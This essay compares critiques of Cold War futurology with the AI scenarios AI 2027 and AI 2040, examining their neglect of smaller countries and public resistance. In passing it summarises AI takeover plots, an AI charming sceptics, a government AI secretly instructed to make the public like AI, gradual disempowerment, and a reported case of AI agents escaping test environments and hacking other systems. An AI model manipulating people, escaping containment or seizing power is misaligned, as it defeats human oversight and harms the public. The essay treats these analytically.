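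The journalist Robert Jungk and Johan Galtung, the Norwegian founder of peace research, objected in *Mankind 2000* (1969) that most developing nations seemed to accept that their future lay in "catching up with the present of the developed nations". If so, only rich countries had a future of their own. Jungk and Galtung thought this gave rich countries power, because whoever defines the future also controls some of the present. They wanted researchers from many more countries to start studying the future as quickly as possible.

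The critics were right that a catch-up table ranks every country on one scale, and that Americans chose the scale. They were less convincing about where the wish to catch up came from, since many governments in poor countries wanted growth for their own reasons. Andersson records that Japan's futurologists were deeply involved in planning the country's high-growth economy, and tried to keep independent thinkers out of the international federation that grew out of Jungk and Galtung's project.

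Ossip Flechtheim, a Ukrainian-born political scientist, objected to both superpowers. He had coined the word "futurology" in the 1940s as a refugee in New York, and he opened his book *Futurologie* with two encyclopedia definitions of the word. The West German encyclopedia defined it as a systematic and critical analysis of future issues, and the East German one as the attempts of bourgeois scientists in imperialist states to forecast the development of capitalism. Flechtheim, himself a Marxist, considered the two systems equally totalitarian and wanted a future that belonged to neither.

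Radovan Richta's research group in Prague was working on a third system. Its book *Civilization at the Crossroads* (1966) argued that technology was changing society so much that Marxists had to make room for individuality and creativity. The group's work inspired citizens to set up societies for discussing the future during the Prague Spring of 1968, and Flechtheim published it in his journal *Futurum*. After the Soviet Union and its allies invaded Czechoslovakia, the group could no longer take part in international meetings. The episode supports both sides, because a forecaster who saw only two possible systems was missing a third that educated people were openly discussing, but one of the two powers was able to stop it.

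The official Soviet position was that Western futurologists took capitalism for granted, while Soviet forecasters relied on the science of Marxism. Soviet forecasters could equally be accused of taking Communism for granted. Igor Bestuzhev-Lada, who directed the social forecasting section of a Soviet Academy institute, contributed an essay called "Bourgeois 'Futurology' and the Future of Mankind" to *The Futurists* (1972), an anthology by the American writer Alvin Toffler. At a congress in Bucharest that year, Western members insisted on the plural "futures" to show that more than one was possible, and a party official objected. Andersson writes that Bestuzhev-Lada was apparently threatened with prison when he got home.

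Each side also expected the other to last. Kahn and Wiener's "surprise-free" projection of the world in 2000 still included the Soviet Union, whose collapse turned out to be the biggest surprise for those who had pictured a world of two powers.

The criticism continued after the Cold War. In *Colonising the future*, the Pakistani-born British writer Ziauddin Sardar (1993) argued that Western scholars had already colonised the history, culture and present of other peoples and were now starting on their future. According to Sardar, early futures research grew out of military and intelligence work and aimed to identify newly independent states that might turn socialist. Sardar also criticised writers such as E. F. Schumacher, who borrowed from Buddhism and offered a gentler counterpart to Kahn's technological optimism, for using other people's traditions to repair the West.

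Sardar also claimed that national plans such as Malaysia's Vision 2020, China 2000 and Mexico 2000 took their priorities from *Global 2000*, a report to the American president, rather than from local people. His only support is a citation of that report, and the Malaysian example is doubtful. Mahathir Mohamad, who launched Vision 2020 as prime minister in 1991, often quarrelled with Western governments, and the plan's aims included an ethical and economically just society. The claim also does not apply to Hudson, since Kahn disliked *Global 2000* so much that he and the economist Julian Simon edited a rebuttal, *The Resourceful Earth* (1984).

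### Brazil, Japan and Vietnam

Hudson also studied particular countries, whose citizens could dispute its work. In Brazil it proposed damming the Amazon to create an inland sea that would provide electricity and a shipping route. Brazilian officers, scholars and politicians attacked the idea as a scheme to put the region under foreign control, and the government did not adopt it. Brazilians also objected to Kahn and Wiener's forecast that the country's income per head would be $506 in 2000, in 1965 dollars. In *Brasil 2001* (1969), the economist Mário Henrique Simonsen, later the country's finance minister, discussed Hudson's gloomy figures and argued that good policy could produce much faster growth. By a rough conversion at market exchange rates, the actual figure was about $700, so Kahn and Wiener were too pessimistic, though by less than their strongest Brazilian critics would have hoped.

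The fullest Latin American alternative, *Catastrophe or New Society?* (1976), responded to the Club of Rome rather than to Hudson. Its world model, built by a team at the Bariloche Foundation in Argentina, estimated how soon each region could give everyone enough food, housing, schooling and health care if it organised its economy for that purpose. The team concluded that the main obstacles were political, not physical. The project was close to what Jungk and Galtung had asked for, since people from a poorer region had chosen its goal themselves.

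Kahn's forecasts about Japan are his best defence. Kahn and Wiener expected Japanese incomes to be close behind American ones by 2000, at a time when many Westerners still thought of Japan as a maker of cheap goods. In *The Emerging Japanese Superstate* (1970), Kahn went further and suggested that Japan's economy might match America's in size by about the end of the century. By 2000 Japan had overtaken the United States in income per head at market exchange rates, but its economy was a little under half the size. Kahn had noticed a country outside the two blocs before most people did, but he expected it to behave like the two superpowers. He thought a superstate would want military power to match its wealth, probably including nuclear weapons, but Japan has never built any.

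Ithiel de Sola Pool, an MIT political scientist who also contributed to the Commission on the Year 2000's volume, made the worst error. He forecast that major fighting in Vietnam would peter out in about 1967, and that most objective observers would regard the result as a substantial American victory. When the volume came out in the summer of 1967, the United States had more than 400,000 troops in Vietnam and was sending more. It withdrew in 1973, and the North took Saigon two years later.

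Pool's forecast makes sense if Vietnam is a place where two systems compete. The outcome depends on how much each side's patron would spend, and the Americans could spend more. This leaves out what the Vietnamese wanted. They had already defeated France in 1954. In 1964 and 1965, researchers at RAND, where Kahn used to work, interviewed prisoners and defectors and found that the guerrillas had high morale and believed they were fighting for their country's independence. A later RAND team gave the Air Force a more welcome message, that bombing was wearing the enemy down. Pool's error was a blind spot and not just a wrong guess, because he could have known about evidence against his forecast and the two-power frame made that evidence easy to discount.

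Kahn's record on Vietnam is mixed. In *Can We Win in Vietnam?* (1968), he and two Hudson colleagues argued that a better strategy could still bring success, while two other Hudson writers, Edmund Stillman and William Pfaff, argued that it could not. Kahn was wrong, but the book also included the correct view.

Critics are right that Hudson measured other countries against America. They are wrong that Kahn saw only two powers, though he expected any third power to act like the first two.

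### Counting the chapters of *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* has 35 dated headings: fifteen before the fork, five in the race ending and fifteen in the slowdown ending. Nine of the headings mention China, national security, geopolitics, or a deal or treaty between the US and China: "China Wakes Up", "China Steals Agent-2", "National Security", "The Geopolitics of Superintelligence", "A US-China Deal?", "AI Alignment in China", "Treaty Verification" and "The Deal", which appears twice.

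Headings can be misleading, so the last column uses a looser rule. It counts any chapter whose main text, excluding footnotes, mentions China, DeepCent, or the contest or treaty between the two countries.

| Part of the story | Dated chapters | Heading qualifies | Text mentions the rivalry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the fork | 15 | 4 | 9 |
| Race ending | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| Slowdown ending | 15 | 4 | 13 |
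| Total | 35 | 9 | 25 |

Judging by its headings, AI 2027 is mostly about AI models, and about a quarter of it is about rivalry. But rivalry appears in the text of about 70 per cent of the chapters. That count includes passing remarks, such as the mention of spies in the January 2027 chapter, but rivalry also decides some outcomes. One is the vote at the fork, where the main argument for keeping Agent-4 in use is that DeepCent is close behind.

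No country other than the United States and China takes a decision that changes the plot. Several of them appear:

- Taiwan makes more than 80 per cent of America's AI chips. Both powers move forces around it and Chinese hawks talk of invading, but nobody in Taiwan does anything.
- Britain has an agreement to see OpenBrain's models before deployment. OpenBrain defines deployment as release to outsiders, so London learns nothing about the internal models until the White House gives its closest intelligence allies limited access.
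- European leaders accuse the United States of "creating rogue AGI" in October 2027 and hold summits to demand a pause. India, Israel and Russia join in, as does China. Nobody who briefs the committee on Agent-4 brings the summits up.
- Russia hints at countermeasures in 2028, and nothing comes of it. Some European leaders call for an AI effort of their own, but Europe's AI is not good enough.
- Countries in the Middle East, Africa and South America look on nervously as they come to matter less.

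The closest thing to an exception comes late in the race ending, when countries around the world let the AIs fill special zones with robots and factories. This is a momentous decision for a government, and it helps the AIs take over. The scenario covers it in half a sentence, which says the countries were not hard to persuade because the early investors had become trillionaires.

Whether this omission matters depends on timing. China steals Agent-2 in February 2027 and the committee votes in October. The only company that makes the machines needed to print the most advanced chips is Dutch. If the Netherlands had blocked sales of those machines in August, OpenBrain could have kept running its existing data centres and would not have felt the shortage until long after the vote. At that speed, AI 2027 can leave the Dutch out without changing the ending. If the same events took five years, it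 could not, because the Dutch, the Taiwanese and the South Koreans (who make most of the specialised memory that AI chips need) would all have time to bargain.

### Chinese readers of the story

Some Chinese readers objected to China's role in the AI 2027 scenario. *Early Chinese Language Media Coverage of the AI 2027 Report* surveyed nine articles, videos, posts and discussions, mostly from 4 to 7 April 2025, and found that many writers had avoided the subject. The most prominent article appeared on Sina Finance, a large financial site, and on the news site The Paper. Its timeline runs from the world's most expensive AI to the last months of human control without mentioning China. Someone posted 46 minutes of a three-hour podcast with Kokotajlo and Alexander, with Chinese subtitles, ending before the part about racing China. A blogger who labelled the scenario science fiction described the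 race, the theft and Taiwan quite faithfully, but the post had 24 views two weeks later.

A discussion on Zhihu, a question-and-answer site, was franker and had about 155,000 views. Many commenters complained of bias against China, and one called the scenario "full of anti-China sentiments". Others suspected it was an attempt to influence American policy. One commenter, Hu Yiming, criticised its treatment of semiconductor controls. Some wanted Beijing to take Taiwan or be tougher on the United States, a small sign that a story about a race between countries can intensify that race.

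The survey covers a few days and mostly people who could read the English original, so it is weak evidence of Chinese opinion in general. It also doesn't establish who removed China from the mainstream article. That could have been a cautious author, an editor or an official, and the scenario's own website remained accessible in China. The surveyors mainly wanted to know whether Beijing had noticed the race to build superhuman AI, which they called crucial for Western strategic planning. They therefore treated Chinese comments largely as clues about the Chinese government, though many were also criticisms that deserved an answer.

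The accusation of bias is only partly right. China does steal the model, and its leaders believe an alignment plan because they want it to be true. But China also seeks an arms control treaty in August 2027, without success. In November the General Secretary, badly frightened by China's own safety researchers, offers large concessions in return for a pause. OpenBrain's leaders ask the president, "Why stop when we are winning?", and the president agrees. In that ending everyone dies, after the Americans have turned down the best chance of preventing it.

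The bias is more noticeable in how much AI 2027 describes what people in each country think. Readers learn OpenBrain's approval rating, what Congress wants, how staff feel about their jobs and who is ahead in the presidential election. On the Chinese side, there are a General Secretary, hawks, doves, spies and engineers. Ordinary Chinese citizens play a significant role only in the slowdown ending, when they protest for democracy in 2030 and the AIs help them overthrow the government. Countries then join a world government that carries the United Nations' name but is obviously under American control. AI 2027 presents this as the more hopeful ending, though not as a recommendation, but a reader in Beijing might understandably not find it hopeful.

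### A deal between two governments

*AI 2040* gives other countries a larger role. The AI Futures Project wants dozens of companies around the world to catch up with the leaders. The agreement starts with the United States and China and, according to Rodriguez and Cox, later includes every country that has a major AI programme or part of the chip supply chain.

Scott Alexander is blunter about other countries' status, writing on Astral Codex Ten that they will join as "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers". They follow the rules and in return get data centres on their territory, access to the AIs and a share of the wealth. He adds that this is not strictly necessary, since no other country can do much with AI, but is "a nice gesture for our utopian scenario". He was giving his own opinion, not the project's. But the bargain he describes looks a lot like the one Jungk and Galtung disliked,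 in which the rest of the world receives a good standard of living and someone else decides what the future will be.

He justifies the two-power arrangement by saying that all the companies that design or make AI chips are in the United States, China or "client states kept on very short leashes". The two governments tell the companies to sell only to licensed customers, and both send inspectors to check.

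There is some evidence that the United States keeps its allies on short leashes. Under American pressure, the Dutch government has kept the most advanced chip-printing machines out of China since 2019. But the most important factories belong to TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips. The plan would send inspectors from Beijing, which claims Taiwan as its own territory, into those factories, and no Taiwanese government could easily agree to that. Washington might be able to force Taiwan to agree, since the island relies on American weapons and perhaps on American troops, but this could cause considerable harm and delay. The plan also requires Canada and Mongolia to host data centres in places that a foreign army could seize.

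The scenario could include Taiwan's consent and still keep the deal. At least three governments would then have to negotiate it, including Taiwan's, which would have something to offer in exchange.

Most critics of the deal have also focused on the United States and China. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, argues that the plan attracts China by giving it access to algorithms and time for its companies to catch up, the concessions Washington is most likely to refuse. He adds that a deal that kept America well ahead would look to Beijing like containment. *AI 2040* responds to the second point. In its scenario, China is losing the race, so an enforced tie is an improvement, and Chinese leaders share the Americans' fears about social disruption and losing control. On the first point, it relies on its stated assumption that America behaves wisely.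 Friedman's objection is serious because the American government would have to give up a lead it currently has.

### Who builds AI and who can limit it

The best defence of the two-power frame is that the United States and China have most of the world's AI computing power. In *AI 2027*, American companies control 70 per cent of it in August 2027 and China controls 10 per cent, leaving about 20 per cent for everyone else. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the United States had about three-quarters of the capacity of the world's AI supercomputers and China about 15 per cent. The leading laboratories are also concentrated in these two countries. The Centre for Future Generations' *The Geopolitics of AGI* says that Europe has no leading frontier AI company, and describes Britain, the United Arab Emirates and Singapore as scrambling to keep some influence.

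If anything, these figures point towards one power. Epoch AI's *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026) estimated that one of China's largest AI data centres had about 7 per cent of the computing capacity of the world's largest, in Tennessee.

China's influence has nevertheless grown in a way that the scenario barely covers. Chinese companies publish the weights of strong models, which anyone with enough computing power can download and run. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (The Record, November 2026) describes a congressional report which found that American companies, including Airbnb and DoorDash, were adopting these models because they were good, cheap and easy to customise. The report called this a security risk and warned that removing the models later would take years.

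In *AI 2027*, by contrast, the Chinese government starts merging its AI companies' research in mid-2026, and their best people end up in a guarded zone beside a nuclear power station. In reality, several Chinese companies were still competing with one another and selling worldwide in late 2026. A company in Brazil or Indonesia can now run a capable model without either government's permission. This weakens the idea that two governments will make all the decisions, but not the idea that two countries build the models, since these models are Chinese. The best of them are still some months behind the leading American models, a gap that would matter enormously if research sped up as much as it does in the story.

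The European Union has more power over AI companies than it has in the scenario, where its leaders can only hold summits. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their makers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (The Next Web, August 2026). Reuters (December 2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI after both disclosed that their AI agents had escaped from test environments and hacked other systems.

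These powers depend on how much the companies want to sell in Europe. Juijn, who discussed the scenario *Europe 2031* in Science|Business' *Europe 2031 scenario offers stark message about consequences of European inaction*, expects computing power to become so scarce that American companies will have little reason to keep serving Europeans. That is plausible if the shortage is severe, but at the moment Europe is a large market and the companies want its customers and revenue.

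Britain is trying persuasion. Its prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants to use the country's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to agree a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of AI incidents and independent checks (UK Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, November 2026). The United States and China both belong to the G20, so they would at least be present. The compact is only a proposal so far, and it would not bind a government that changed its mind.

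*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025), from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, proposes that "bridge powers", the countries between the two AI powers, pool resources for the expensive early stage of training and concentrate on promising areas of research where they do not need to match American spending. It also suggests that they specialise in reliable AI for industries that cannot tolerate mistakes. It cites Airbus and CERN, the European physics laboratory, as precedents. Both took decades to succeed, but the Initiative warns that members would have to act before a world of two AI powers becomes settled.

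The evidence on computing power shows who can build the most advanced AI, and the events of 2026 show that others can use it, regulate it or argue about it. *AI 2027* is about building advanced AI, and it mentions the other countries but doesn't show them doing anything. *AI 2040* is also about rules, so leaving out Taiwan's consent is a more serious flaw there. By the standard set out at the start, the scenarios partly repeat Hudson's fault.

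The Commission's investigations will test how much the other countries matter. Some lawyers think a research exemption puts the companies' internal testing outside European law. If an order from Brussels nevertheless leads Anthropic or OpenAI to change how it tests models in California, a government outside the two powers will have done something that no such government does in *AI 2027*.

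## Checking whether society can change course

Critics also said that Hudson's futurists overlooked social change, which is unfair if taken literally. The first entry in the multifold trend is the spread of what Kahn and Wiener called "Sensate" culture, sociologist Pitirim Sorokin's term for a society that is worldly, practical and fond of pleasure. They expected it to keep spreading and worried about its effect on the middle class.

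The better version of the complaint is that Kahn and Wiener extended culture into the future the same way they extended population or income. But societies also change because people hold meetings, go on strike, sue, vote and break the law, often to stop a trend that others take for granted. Kahn and Wiener mentioned new mass movements, but only on the list of surprises they excluded from their baseline.

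### Nisbet's pterodactyls

In *The Year 2000 and All That*, the sociologist Robert Nisbet (1968) attacked the idea of a trend. He joked that statisticians in ancient Egypt must have calculated how many pyramids there would be in two thousand years, and that someone before them must have done the same for pterodactyls. He didn't object to such calculations, but he thought they were informative only about the present.

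Nisbet argued that a trend is a pattern people find afterwards. Historians select past events, arrange them in a line, and describe the line as if it had grown like a plant. But small changes do not add up to big ones on their own, and one event following another does not prove that the first caused the second. Forecasters can safely predict only that existing things, such as schools, families and magazines, will persist. He attributed real change to "the Random Event, the Maniac, the Prophet, and the Genius". When forecasters said they would set those aside and study other kinds of change, Nisbet replied that no other kind was worth studying.

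Nisbet's argument goes too far, because some trends have identifiable causes. Kahn and Wiener's population figure came out close because most of the people who would have children by 2000 were already alive in 1967 or soon would be. His argument also excuses the forecasters, since nobody can blame them for failing to foresee a maniac. And it leaves out movements, which are neither random nor the work of one genius. The National Association for the Advancement of Colored People had been organising and suing for nearly sixty years by the time he wrote, and anyone who wanted to know whether segregation would last could have followed its work.

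The media theorist Marshall McLuhan and his co-author were ruder. McLuhan and Nevitt (1972), in *Take Today*, wrote that Kahn and Wiener's projections "have no human content whatever" and showed as much warmth as most science fiction. They offered no example, and the insult is hard to square with the pages on culture. Their proposed remedy is more interesting. They wanted humanists to turn the projections into "creative social dialogue", so that people could discuss a forecast and not merely receive it. (McLuhan was an odd person to make this complaint, since his own critics accused him of thinking that television and print did most of the work in history.)

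### Women, race, the environment and students

Four movements make a fair test of the 1967 text, because each was already visible when Kahn and Wiener were writing.

Women's work is the clearest case. None of the thirteen tendencies in Kahn and Wiener's multifold trend concerns women. Their list of innovations includes cheap, reliable birth control and more mechanised housekeeping, but they did not explore what women might do with the time saved. About 34 per cent of American women had jobs or were looking for them in 1950, about 41 per cent in 1967 and 60 per cent by 2000. This was the sort of trend they liked, long, steady and recorded in official figures, and it changed the family incomes they were trying to forecast. The subject was not obscure, since the anthropologist Margaret Mead discussed the roles of men and women in the same issue of *Daedalus*.

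Feminist writers of the 1970s and 1980s mostly criticised the wider habit rather than Kahn by name. The novelist Joanna Russ complained in "The Image of Women in Science Fiction" (1970) that writers who could imagine other galaxies filled them with American suburban marriages, which she called "intergalactic suburbia". The sociologist Elise Boulding, who had translated a Dutch study of images of the future, argued in *The Underside of History* (1976) that historians had left out most of what women did. A forecaster who extends the written record repeats that omission. In *More Work for Mother* (1983), the historian Ruth Schwartz Cowan showed that household appliances had done little to shorten the housewife's week, because they mainly replaced work that husbands, children and servants used to do, and standards of cleanliness rose. Her finding bears directly on Kahn and Wiener's mechanised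 housekeeping, because the machines arrived without the expected social effect.

Kahn and Wiener listed a world divided along racial lines as a possible surprise, but their trends did not include the civil rights movement. Congress had passed the Civil Rights Act in 1964, and 34 people had died in the Watts riots in Los Angeles in 1965. Riots broke out in Detroit and Newark in July 1967, the summer the *Daedalus* issue came out.

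Kahn and Wiener treated the environment as an engineering problem. New techniques for preserving or improving it appear among the innovations that they thought almost everybody would welcome. The list also includes the use of nuclear explosives for excavation. The Atomic Energy Commission had already tried to arrange to blast out a harbour in Alaska this way. The technology would more or less have worked, but Iñupiat villagers and some of the project's own biologists objected, and the Commission shelved the plan in 1962, five years before Kahn and Wiener published their list. The whole American programme ended in 1977.

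They came closest with students, foreseeing that young people in a rich society might feel alienated and lose interest in work. They did not foresee that young people would organise, although police had arrested about 800 protesters at Berkeley in December 1964. In April 1968 students occupied buildings at Columbia University, where Daniel Bell, the Commission's chairman, was a professor. The students were protesting against a gymnasium that many people in neighbouring Harlem opposed, and against the university's ties to a military research institute.

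The criticism is justified, because the movements changed American law, work and industry within a few years and information about them was available. Listing "mass movements" as a possible surprise is too general to count as considering them.

But many of the critics missed the same things. Heilbroner asked about capitalism and work but not about women, whose arrival in the workforce did most to upset his forecast. Nisbet's four agents of change include no organisation. McLuhan and Nevitt's attack on Kahn and Wiener did not mention the first Earth Day, which had drawn some twenty million Americans two years earlier.

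### Feedback that only makes things worse

The same argument has reappeared in the AI literature. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity*, criticises two accounts in which humanity loses control slowly rather than through a sudden AI takeover. Kulveit and colleagues describe "gradual disempowerment", in which AI replaces people in the economy, culture and government until institutions no longer serve them. Kasirzadeh describes smaller harms, such as manipulation, surveillance and economic instability, that build up and weaken the safeguards against each other until society collapses.

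Jedlička objects that both accounts include only feedback that makes matters worse. For example, job losses weaken democracy, which weakens regulation, which speeds up job losses. Societies also have feedback that corrects problems, much as a thermostat turns the heating off when a room gets too warm. When something goes wrong, people notice, and some of them try to stop it.

The first mechanism Jedlička would add is how people interpret events. If customers believe a sound bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money and it fails. Similarly, whether the public blames AI for a round of layoffs may matter more than whether AI caused it.

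People then organise, as the Luddites did when these English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812. Farm labourers smashed threshing machines in the 1830s, and in 2023 Hollywood writers went on strike and demanded rules on the use of AI. Jedlička expects people whose jobs depend on AI to organise as well. They could form an "AI-loyalist" bloc and defend the industry against "anti-AI radicals".

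The early examples are weaker evidence than they look. The British government sent thousands of soldiers against the Luddites and made breaking machines a capital crime, and the machines stayed. Jedlička concedes that the direct effects of such resistance were often short-lived. The Luddites show that people will resist, but the Hollywood writers, who won limits on how studios could use AI, are better evidence that resistance can work.

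The third mechanism is lock-in, where an early choice becomes too difficult to reverse. Parliament settled the width of British railway track in 1846. In the United States, the Union's victory in the Civil War helped one gauge replace more than twenty. Today's choice between publishing model weights and keeping them private could be similarly lasting. Lock-in supports the argument less than the other mechanisms do, because it makes it harder for society to change course, the outcome Kulveit and colleagues feared.

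Finally, technology spreads unevenly. The European Union regulates AI more strictly than the United States and has more generous social security, while the Chinese Communist Party controls both its country's AI companies and much of what the public reads about them. Jedlička therefore expects several different outcomes rather than one "global and permanent" loss of control. On this point *AI 2027* is better than the two gradual accounts, because it includes separate American and Chinese programmes and conflict inside each country.

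Jedlička combines the mechanisms into a "social singularity". The technological singularity is the moment when AI starts to run away from us. The social singularity comes when people expect this so strongly that their reaction changes how AI develops, perhaps before AI is able to run away. A forecast of runaway AI could then prevent it. The idea is plausible but hard to test, since Jedlička allows that the reaction could stop AI, fail to stop it, or strengthen the people already in charge, and that nobody can predict when the reaction will come.

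Kulveit and colleagues also argue that governments and companies have looked after people partly because they needed them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers, and the critique does not deal with this argument properly. The writers could strike because studios needed scripts. If AI can write the scripts, staff the tax office and guard the government, the old ways of resisting lose their force. Kulveit and colleagues may be wrong that an AI-equipped security force would prevent a revolt, but they did consider the possibility, if only briefly.

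### One technology in several societies

In *Scenarios of AI and Scenarios of the Society*, Virmajoki and Laakkonen (2024) suggest a way to build social change into a scenario from the start. They propose writing one set of scenarios for the technology and another for the world around it, then "injecting" each version of the technology into each version of the world.

They illustrate this with the atomic bomb. Suppose physicists had worked out how to build one in the early 1930s. The physics would have been the same, but the bomb would have arrived during the Depression, with Hitler rearming and Japan expanding in China. Governments might have fought short nuclear wars or been frightened into diplomacy. Either way, the Cold War as we know it would probably not have followed. Their everyday example is a program that finds links between research in different university departments. It could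 start many collaborations at a university that had already begun to break down its departments, and none at one that had not.

The method keeps the writer from assuming that today's society is the only possible one, but it doesn't determine which worlds to choose, and a writer who picks four dull worlds will get dull scenarios. The UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030* takes a similar approach. It groups five scenarios by whether AI progress slows, continues or takes off, and varies other things within the groups, including whether the public trusts AI and how many jobs it replaces.

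*AI 2027* has two endings that start from the same technology and the same society, including Agent-4 and an angry public. They differ in how a committee of ten votes. A version with an injected social change might keep Agent-4 but put it in a country where Congress had already passed a licensing law, or where a third of software engineers belonged to a union.

### Where the public acts in *AI 2027*

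The table lists the passages in the story where the public, or an institution outside the executive branch and the AI companies, acts or wants something. It leaves out the appendices. It includes the staff protests because they are the closest thing in the story to a strike.

| When | What people do | What happens next | Does it change the plot? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2026 | 10,000 people protest against AI in Washington | Nothing | No |
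| Mid-2027 | People worried about their jobs protest, and AI becomes deeply unpopular | The White House offers job training and unemployment insurance, and keeps racing | No |
| October 2027 | A whistleblower goes to the press, the public is furious and Congress issues subpoenas | The government sets up the committee that oversees OpenBrain | Yes |
| October 2027 | OpenBrain's staff protest | The chief executive keeps the job | Slightly |
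| Race, November 2027 | Most Americans favour talks with China | The president refuses | No |
| Race, 2027–29 | Some officials refuse to use Agent-5, and sceptics warn about it | Rivals who use it outdo the officials, and everyone ignores the sceptics | No |
| Slowdown, October 2027 | The public puts "immense" pressure on the committee | It votes 6–4 to slow down, partly for this reason | Yes |
| Slowdown, to early 2028 | Activists want a basic income, and populists want stricter controls | Congress sends payments to displaced workers | No |
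| Slowdown, March 2028 | Committee members expect Congress, the public and the courts to object if they rig the election | Both main parties get equal access to the AI | Yes |
| Slowdown, July 2028 | The public wants a treaty with China | This is one of several reasons for signing it | In part |
| Slowdown, autumn 2028 | Voters ask who controls the AIs, then elect the vice president | The committee stays in charge | No |
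| Slowdown, 2029 | Some people turn to religion or reject consumerism | The government mostly leaves them to it | No |
| Slowdown, 2030 | Chinese citizens protest for democracy | The AIs, which had planned this for years, help to overthrow the government | Yes, but the AIs run it |

The scenario goes further than Kahn and Wiener did. It includes a mass reaction that happens for understandable reasons and helps bring about the ending in which people survive. Because the committee splits 6–4 in either direction, two members changing their minds would reverse the decision, and a public outcry might well persuade two.

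The public still appears more as a poll result than as people with plans. OpenBrain's net approval is minus 35 per cent in July 2027, close to minus 40 in August, and about minus 20 the following March. No union or school does anything, nobody sues, and religion offers only private comfort. The 10,000 protesters of late 2026 start no organisation, or none that has any effect.

After the fork, the race ending does explain why people don't resist. The AIs manage the economy so well that people are happy to lose their jobs. Agent-5 is charming, and talking to it makes most sceptics less suspicious. Above all, nothing goes visibly wrong until mid-2030. Even in the hopeful ending, the government releases a version of its AI with secret instructions to make the public like AI more. The scenario deserves more credit for giving these reasons than if it had simply left resistance out.

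Their weakness is that they all work in the same direction. In July 2027, a tenth of Americans, most of them young, consider an AI a close friend. This is believable, since Jedlička describes experiments in which children grew attached within days to robots that could not speak. But psychologists also find that people who feel pushed around tend to push back. Discovering that an AI friend had taken orders from the government would give people a strong grievance, but nobody in the story discovers it.

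### A country where 8 per cent have jobs

*AI 2040* makes a much larger claim about society, that only 8 per cent of Americans have paid work by 2036–37. About 60 per cent of American adults have jobs today. Unemployment reached about 25 per cent in the Depression, and in the following years the New Deal was introduced and union membership roughly tripled. A far bigger change in about a decade ought to produce politics on at least that scale, even if everyone is paid generously.

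Kokotajlo agrees that it would. He told Luisa Rodriguez that political factions would be "totally destroyed and rebuilt", and that new ideologies, many built on ideas that AIs had discovered, would replace the old ones. He compared this to how the Industrial Revolution changed religion and politics as well as wealth. According to Rodriguez and Cox (2026), he thinks the outcome could be good, depending on policy.

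Kokotajlo, the plan's lead author, does consider social change. Kahn and Wiener expected culture to become more worldly, and it is hard to say who would have brought that about. Kokotajlo expects factions to dissolve and re-form, but he doesn't identify who would reorganise them either. This gap matters for the plan because the new factions would vote. One might want to abolish the limit on AI capability and another might want to shut down the data centres, and either policy would end the agreement with China. A third might want a larger dividend, and it would probably win because people without jobs would be an overwhelming majority of voters.

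Losing their jobs would also weaken people's power to strike, because a general strike by 8 per cent of the population would only be an inconvenience. Kulveit and colleagues' argument therefore applies to the good future too, where people would depend almost entirely on elections, courts and free speech. *AI 2040* does more to protect these than *AI 2027*. Companies in *AI 2040* publish their research, so people can find out what values the AIs have and choose among several equally good AIs. Kokotajlo thinks this would stop any one company from using its AIs to manipulate elections.

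The plan is also meant to be reversible, and governments can destroy the new data centres if the agreement fails. But they cannot restore the jobs so easily, because after several years firms would have reorganised around machines and many workers would have forgotten how to do the work.

### The votes of 3 November 2026

Events in 2026 offer an early check on how people react. In *AI 2027*, the only public reaction that year is one protest. *The People vs. AI* (Chow and Booth, 2026) described nearly 200 activists from both parties gathering in Virginia to oppose data centres, and also reported protests and legal action. On 3 November, voters across the country decided local ballot measures on data centres, and most of the results went against the industry.

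*AI 2027* was right about the public mood but underestimated how quickly people would turn it into rules. Its authors might fairly reply that the rules have had little effect. A company turned down by one town can try thousands of others. Campaigners against data centres talk mostly about electricity bills, water and air pollution, not superintelligence, so their campaigns are only weak evidence for Jedlička's idea that fear of runaway AI will change its course.

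The timing also supports *AI 2027*. A big data centre takes a year or two to build, so a site rejected in November 2026 would not have been running by the time Agent-4 appears, and the measures would hardly have affected the committee's vote in October 2027. If the same events took until 2030 or later, the measures could matter a good deal, since *AI 2027* attributes about half of AI progress to growth in computing power.

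The votes are a bigger problem for what happens after the fork. In both endings, the United States sets up special economic zones in 2028, where AIs direct the building of factories and the government waives red tape. No town in the story objects, but in reality local voters had just used that red tape to stop much smaller projects. The federal government could try to override them, but it would probably need Congress and would certainly face lawsuits. *AI 2040* has the same problem for longer, because an economy that doubles every year needs places to put the factories and power stations. If American towns could refuse them and Chinese towns could not, the two countries would not stay level, and keeping them level is a large part of the plan.

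### Whether it all happens too fast

The natural defence of *AI 2027* is that society reacts more slowly than the AIs do. In the race ending, the leak comes less than three months before December 2027, which is probably the last month in which people could have kept control. Kokotajlo gave a milder version of this argument when he discussed the slower plan. He said that social progress depends on humans "who are only thinking at 1x speed", and that with AI assistants the pace would be somewhere between that of humans and that of AIs.

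Societies can move faster than this suggests. When OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive in November 2023, nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. In late 2022, China's government began to abandon its strict Covid controls within about two weeks of nationwide protests. In December 2024, South Korea's president declared martial law late one evening and backed down before dawn, after crowds gathered and legislators climbed into the parliament building to vote against it.

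In each case people could see what had happened, wanted something simple, and had a way to get it. The leak in *AI 2027* meets the first two conditions. A newspaper reports that a secret AI is out of control, and the obvious demand is to switch it off. The story develops the third condition less. Congress sends out subpoenas, which are slow, but nobody asks a judge for an emergency order, which can be granted within a day. The request might fail, because the administration would plead national security and judges often defer to that. But it would still give someone besides the committee of ten a chance to say no.

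OpenBrain's staff are another. They protest successfully to keep their chief executive but do not refuse to work with Agent-4. In June 2027, removing all the humans would halve the speed of research. By September they can barely follow what the AIs are doing, and a walkout would achieve much less. In this story, the defence is right about the last few months, which gives people a reason to act earlier. It does not explain why almost nobody organises between the Washington protest of late 2026 and the spring of 2027, when AI research is still only two to four times faster than normal.

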